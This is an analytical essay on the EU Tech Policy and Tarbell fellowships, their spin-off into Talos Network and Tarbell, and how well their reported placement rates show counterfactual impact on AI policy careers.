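In November 2022 little could be learned about outcomes, because the six fellows on placements had not finished their placements. Later results from so few people would also have been weak evidence. If four of seven had gone on to policy jobs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

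The first cohort showed that suitable people would apply, that think tanks would host them, and that the team could organise the programme within a few months. This justified a second round, but it did not show that the fellowship worked better than the founders' other programmes, which they were dropping largely on judgement. They planned to review after a year whether to expand, maintain or close each fellowship.

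### Why journalism stayed

The founders kept journalism partly to test whether the fellowship format would work in another career. They also thought that journalists could encourage good policies and hold powerful people to account. In *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (2022), posted that September, Crosson offered early-career journalists a year of support to cover subjects such as global poverty and existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. Each fellow would receive up to $50,000, a mentor and two weeks of training in Oxford.

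Over 950 people applied for up to ten places. This gave the founders a wide choice, but it also suggests that plenty of people already wanted to be journalists. The career was neglected only in a narrower sense. When the Tarbell Fellowship recruited for 2024, it said that people worried about advanced AI seldom considered journalism. By then the programme had narrowed to AI and related technologies. Funding a journalist was also expensive, since at the maximum rates one Tarbell stipend would have paid for between three and four policy placements.

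The 2024 plan included a better test of whether employers valued the fellows. Training for Good would pay the fellows for their first six months at a news outlet, and the outlet would pay for the remaining three to six months. An outlet that spends its own money on a fellow gives stronger evidence of the fellow's worth than a think tank that accepts one for free.

### EU law as a lever

The founders made their fullest case for working in Brussels when they opened applications for the second policy fellowship in late 2022. They argued that AI might cause a global catastrophe, that governments could reduce that risk, and that many people in AI safety were neglecting the EU. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, a broad law on the technology. The founders expected the fellows to arrive in time for the end of the negotiations. They thought fellows could then help write the technical standards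 that would put the law into practice, work on enforcement, prepare for a later revision, or work on international agreements, for example on export controls.

Much of the case rested on the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. A company may follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or another government may copy the rules. The syllabus used the EU's data protection law as its example. The founders pointed out that the AI Act would not have this effect unless somebody enforced it. Charity Entrepreneurship expected four to eight people to move into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe in 2023, and thought they would indirectly influence American and British regulation too. *AI policy careers in the EU*, an earlier careers guide, had already described European standards as very influential abroad.

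This adds steps to the end of the theory of change, though the placement removed some from the start. A fellow has to affect a think tank's work, that work has to affect a rule, companies have to follow the rule outside Europe, and the rule has to make AI safer. The founders did not estimate the probability of any of these steps. Their strongest argument is the one from January 2022, that a junior person can matter in a field with few experts. Technical standards are a good example, because they attract less attention than the law itself but determine much of what it requires in practice.

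### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The founders lengthened the placements and raised the pay after the first year. Van Putten announced the next version in *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* (2023).

| | 2022, as announced | 2023, as announced | Early 2024, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online study | 6 weeks | 6 to 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time in Brussels | 1 week | 2 separate weeks | 10 days |
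| Placement | about 3 months | about 5 months | 4 to 6 months |
| Monthly stipend on placement | €1,250 to €1,750 | €1,750 to €2,250 | up to €2,250 |

In the second Brussels week in 2023, fellows were to write a policy proposal using their summer reading, practising the skill that the January 2022 guests had found scarce. Selection also became stricter, with an extra round of small tests, a two-hour task and a personality test. The organisers, who had looked for excellent academic records in 2022, now asked for ambition, grit, a passion for AI and the ability to work under pressure.

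For 2024 van Putten replaced the job-application track with a "training track", which offered the course, the Brussels trip and coaching. He mentioned stipends only for placements. This made it cheaper to take people who did not need a placement. The charity also decided to run two cohorts a year and expected to support more than 30 fellows in 2024, about as many as in all previous years combined. Training for Good's *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead* attributed this expansion to encouraging early indicators, though an external evaluation was still under way.

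The cohort starting in July 2024 could also specialise in international governance. By then Training for Good had spun the fellowship off into a new organisation, which relaxed the citizenship rule to a strong preference. In exceptional cases it would accept people who wanted to work on technology policy in Britain or the United States, countries the founders had hoped to influence through Brussels.

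## What became of the strategy, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 Training for Good advertised for someone to spin its policy fellowship out into a separate organisation, the Talos Institute, named after the bronze giant that guarded Europa in Greek myth. Open Philanthropy provided most of the funding, which would last until about the end of 2024.

The institute became Talos Network. By September 2024 the fellowship had its present name, the Talos Fellowship, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024). The journalism fellowship became a second organisation, Tarbell. Each organisation had a budget of over $1.5 million in 2024, according to Talos's talent lead, David Conrad, in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Their combined budgets were at least 17 times the seed grant the founders had started with three years earlier.

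Crosson ran Talos as interim director, then decided to leave and focus on Tarbell. Talos was looking for a chief executive again in 2025, so the December 2023 search had evidently not produced a lasting leader.

Van Putten probably left Training for Good between the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024. Charity Entrepreneurship still listed him as a director shortly before October 2023. The December advertisement gives only Crosson as a contact, which suggests that van Putten was already leaving. He had met the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman in June 2023, and on 26 March 2024 Bregman introduced him in The School for Moral Ambition's *After 10 Years of Writing, It’s Time to Take Action* (2024) as a co-founder of a new foundation.

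### The results Talos reports

Talos Network says that 58 of its 83 alumni, or 70%, moved into roles contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety between 2022 and 2025. They work at the EU's AI Office, the British government's AI Security Institute, the OECD, national parliaments, and think tanks such as RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies.

This is encouraging, because the step from a temporary placement to a job looked weakest in 2022. It is also better than Talos planned. Conrad's target for 2030 was to graduate over 400 fellows and move over 200 of them, about half, into AI policy careers.

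Talos bases this rate on only 83 people, although the same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100, and it does not explain the difference. It may have left out recent graduates who had not yet had time to find work, which would be reasonable. If it left out people it could not trace, the true rate is probably lower.

In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network said it had 130 alumni, with "over 70%" in roles that "directly shape" AI safety policy, which would mean at least 91 people. This was a stronger claim than its earlier one, which referred to roles that contribute to AI policy and safety. The earlier description would cover a junior researcher at a think tank, who seldom shapes policy directly.

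Talos also says that a survey of hiring organisations ranked it the world's second-best source of AI policy talent. The survey, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), supports a more limited claim. Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Asked about the best ways to build skills, respondents named six programmes more than once. The Talos Fellowship came second, behind BlueDot's AI safety courses and ahead of MATS, a large research fellowship. The question was about AI safety in general, not only policy, and 80,000 Hours did not publish how many people named each programme. With 38 respondents, a few mentions could separate second place from fifth. Still, it is a good sign that employers named Talos without being prompted.

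For an outside count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including 62 from Talos. By his quick and partly subjective estimate, about 80% of the whole group still worked in AI safety. He defined AI safety work loosely, so the figure is hard to compare with Talos's 70%, but it suggests that high rates are normal among such programmes.

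Clay also found that 20 of the 62 Talos fellows had done another of these fellowships, a larger share than average. Eleven had done one before Talos, so they were already on their way into the field, and twelve did one afterwards. When somebody gets a job after doing two programmes, both can count it as a success.

### Would they have got there anyway?

Israel Mason-Williams wrote in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (2025) that Talos chose him as one of 20 fellows from "thousands of applicants". People who pass such a competitive selection would often do well without the fellowship, so a placement rate cannot show how much difference the fellowship made.

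In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) wrote that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. A reader had raised the second point with Talos in November 2025, asking about the people employers would have hired instead.

This table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the answer. The "average advantage" is how much more useful a fellow is than the person who would otherwise have been hired, and it counts as 100% where the post would have stayed empty.

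| | Crowded job market (invented) | Scarce candidates (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 100 | 100 |
| Work in AI policy afterwards | 70 | 70 |
| Would have done so without the fellowship | 40 | 40 |
| Brought in by the fellowship | 30 | 30 |
| Average advantage over the person otherwise hired | 10% | 60% |
| Gain, in full careers' worth of work | 3 | 18 |

Both columns have a placement rate of 70%, but the second has six times as many careers gained. Talos has budgeted €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year. That is at most €50,000 per fellow, because the budget also covers other programmes. At that price, 100 fellows cost €5 million, or about €71,000 for each person in an AI policy job. But the cost per career gained is about €1.7 million in the first column and €280,000 in the second.

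The 80,000 Hours survey points towards the second column, as respondents said they had trouble hiring European citizens who know about AI, and people with policy experience. On the other side, Thomas-Walters cites a review in which Weronika Żurek finds that the shortage is mostly of senior people and expects research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 juniors in 2026. But those juniors are mainly researchers, and few are likely to want a job in Brussels.

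The example also omits some benefits. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Thomas-Walters that his programme mainly tries to get people into the field faster, which has value even if they would have entered it eventually. Other readers pointed out that a fellowship saves employers the work of finding and judging candidates. An applicant who loses a job to a fellow may also do something useful elsewhere.

### The review that did not appear

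Thomas-Walters, who specialises in evaluation and has no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them, including Talos. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. She suggested comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones about 18 months after the decision, using career histories, which are mostly public.

Talos had only 12 fellows in its first cohort, but it is now about large enough on its own to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 50% of those applicants and 70% of fellows found policy work, a simple comparison would need roughly 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

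One objection to this method is that it leaves out the two or three best participants, who may be the main reason for running a programme. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. She is probably right that they would enter the field anyway, but what they achieve there could still depend on the people they met through the programme.

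Training for Good had promised something close to what she asked for. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, outside reviewers would estimate the counterfactual impact of the policy fellowship in October 2023 and follow up on Tarbell in March 2024. By default, the charity would share the full review with donors and publish as much of it as possible. In December 2023 it said it expected to publish the results in early 2024.

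Thomas-Walters found in 2026 that Talos had published no impact report, and that its 70% figure appeared only in an appeal for donations.

Someone began an analysis that is probably connected with the review. The unsigned draft, on the data analysis website Observable (2023), was last edited on 13 November 2023. It compares fellowship participants with a control group. The planned measures include job placements weighted by importance, particular moments of impact, and whether fellows felt they had learned anything or made useful contacts. The draft also lists ways to judge cause and effect without a randomised trial, such as checking how much of the syllabus fellows used in their jobs. It is unfinished, and one sentence breaks off halfway, so it cannot support any conclusion about the fellowship.

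An unfavourable result could explain the silence, but so could the fact that a small team was splitting in two. The main funder may also know more than the public does. Kidd said that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and that he expected it had done the same with its other large grantees.

### A return to experienced people

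In 2022 the founders restricted themselves to people in their first five years of work, a rule both successor organisations have since loosened. Tarbell now takes "early and mid-career journalists", according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, and pays for nine-month placements at newsrooms that have included The Guardian, Bloomberg and NBC News. Talos created a separate Policy Leaders Programme for people with ten or more years of experience, similar to the executives the founders had hoped to recruit through a retreat in 2021.

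Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) describes two tracks. People with at least eight years of experience can get a 12-month placement at about €5,000 a month. Those with at least twelve can take the training without a placement and bring AI governance into their current jobs. The online course takes about ten hours a week for six weeks in September and October 2026, so participants can keep working. Everyone also spends a week in Brussels.

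Talos argues that mid-career professionals could go straight into senior positions or start organisations, but face particular obstacles to changing jobs. It estimated that a 12-month senior placement would cost €50,000, compared with €20,000 for a six-month junior one. At the advertised pay, the senior placement would cost €60,000. A senior fellow therefore costs only 25% to 50% more per month, but two and a half to three times as much per placement. If the purpose is to move people into the field, each senior recruit has to achieve proportionally more than a junior one to justify the cost.

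The employers 80,000 Hours surveyed give some support to both sides. They said that one to three years of policy experience was plenty to start having an impact, which favours the founders' 2022 decision. But they also struggled to find chiefs of staff, a job that requires skill in building organisations. Talos has since called the first pilot of the senior programme "strong", without giving figures.

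Talos is also starting to help create new employers. It is testing an incubator inside the fellowship and plans a separate programme from February 2027, with money and support for people who want to found AI policy organisations in Europe. Its alumni have already co-founded three, including the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. A fellowship that only fills existing posts can do little to reduce the number of juniors looking for jobs. The incubator and the new programme return to Todd's point from 2021, that too few people could create those jobs.

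### American money and European governments

Open Philanthropy recommended $461,069 for Training for Good, mainly to support two cohorts of the policy fellowship. Talos later received $662,378, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support*, and then two more grants totaling $1,493,840, according to Good Ventures. All these grants total about $2.6 million.

Talos now thinks this dependence on one American funder is probably the greatest obstacle to offering new kinds of placement. Government bodies and think tanks can be wary of who pays for an outside fellow, and some have rules against taking staff funded entirely by a single US donor. In late 2025 Talos expected earlier donors to cover about 80% of its 2026 budget. It wanted to raise the remaining €500,000 from new sources, starting with €200,000 for placements in European government institutions.

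Progress has been modest. Conrad's earlier appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant, roughly 5% of Talos's annual budget (*Talos Network*, 2026). The grant makes Talos less dependent on one donor, but the institute is also American, campaigns on AI policy and hosts Talos fellows. A European ministry worried about foreign influence might not find the institute much more reassuring.

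Talos admits that it does not know whether government placements do more good than think tank ones. In March 2025, van Putten had joined a discussion of much the same question in the comments on Joris's Forum post, *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble* (2025). He said he had heard of several people under 30 with a fairly large influence on AI and biological risk policy inside the European Commission, perhaps because these were new areas. This fits the lesson about newcomers that he and Crosson had published in 2022. But outsiders tend to hear about young officials when they succeed, and one of the three Commission staff Joris had met thought he had achieved nothing in two years.

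Van Putten also asked why Joris had written so little about think tanks, campaign groups and national governments. Joris had been ill on the day the campaigners spoke. Lauren Mee of Animal Advocacy Careers, which had organised the week, argued in reply for working on the inside first. She said that people there are harder to replace, and that after a few years they are worth more to campaign groups, which look for inside experience when they hire lobbyists.

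That counts against the usual order at Talos, where fellows most often start at a think tank. But Commission jobs are hard to get, as Joris had noted, and a think tank will take a graduate within months if somebody else pays. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* announced three fellows at once, all paid for by Talos.

### Van Putten at the School for Moral Ambition

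Van Putten is now executive director of the School for Moral Ambition, according to its *Our team* page. He founded it with Bregman, the designer Harald Dunnink, the former banker Julia van Boven and the entrepreneur Ruben Timmerman. The School encourages people to leave conventional careers and work on neglected problems. Van Putten first directed its fellowships. His team chose the first 22 fellows in four rounds over two months, according to the School's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships*.

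Bregman had wanted to scale up what van Putten had done at Training for Good, but he described it rather generously. He wrote that van Putten had lured experts away from big technology companies, whereas the fellowship mostly recruited students and recent graduates. He also credited the fellows with significant contributions to the EU's AI Act, but gave no examples. They may have had some influence, since Charity Entrepreneurship reported that some former fellows were advising members of the European Parliament on the law.

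For its 2024 fellowship, The School for Moral Ambition mainly sought applicants with around ten years of work experience and required at least three. Fellows received a salary throughout a month of intensive training and six months at an advocacy group or think tank. Van Putten kept the paid placement that Training for Good had settled on in 2022, but returned to working on several causes, as it had in 2021.

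The School for Moral Ambition says in its current self-description, *A movement of ambitious idealists*, that it has placed 92 fellows since 2024 to work on tobacco, factory farming and fair taxation. It now names "AI in Europe" as a fourth cause, although its European fellowships for 2026 covered only food, tobacco and tax. The School introduces the AI cause by citing the United States' control of 74% of the world's computing power and Europe's control of less than 7%, whereas Training for Good had justified its fellowship mainly by the risk of a global catastrophe.

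Experienced people are harder to move into high-impact work than graduates. In the Foresight Institute podcast *Jan-WIllem van Putten on How to build a career that actually changes*, van Putten discussed the bottlenecks that keep talented people out of such work, and the difficulty of leaving a prestigious career once spending has risen with salary. In 2022 he and his co-founders had mostly blamed the lack of a clear route, which a fellowship provides, but a fellowship can only postpone a permanent pay cut.

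Van Putten set out the case for the School's model in 2026, in *Europe’s biggest policy fights need more than politicians*. He wrote that the EU spends over €50 billion a year on farm subsidies, yet the groups trying to reform them have a fraction of the industry's resources. These groups, he argued, lack people, above all experienced lawyers, economists and communicators, more than ideas or political will. He reported that most of the first European cohort had stayed in the field and that several had taken permanent jobs with their hosts, but he gave no figures or comparison group for these outcomes.

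This is the skill bottleneck of 2021 again, except that Training for Good's founders had described a movement with too few people to spend its money. Van Putten says the groups that the School helps are underfunded and compete for staff with firms that pay several times as much. A fellowship gives such a group six months of skilled work for free, but the group has to find a salary to keep the fellow afterwards.
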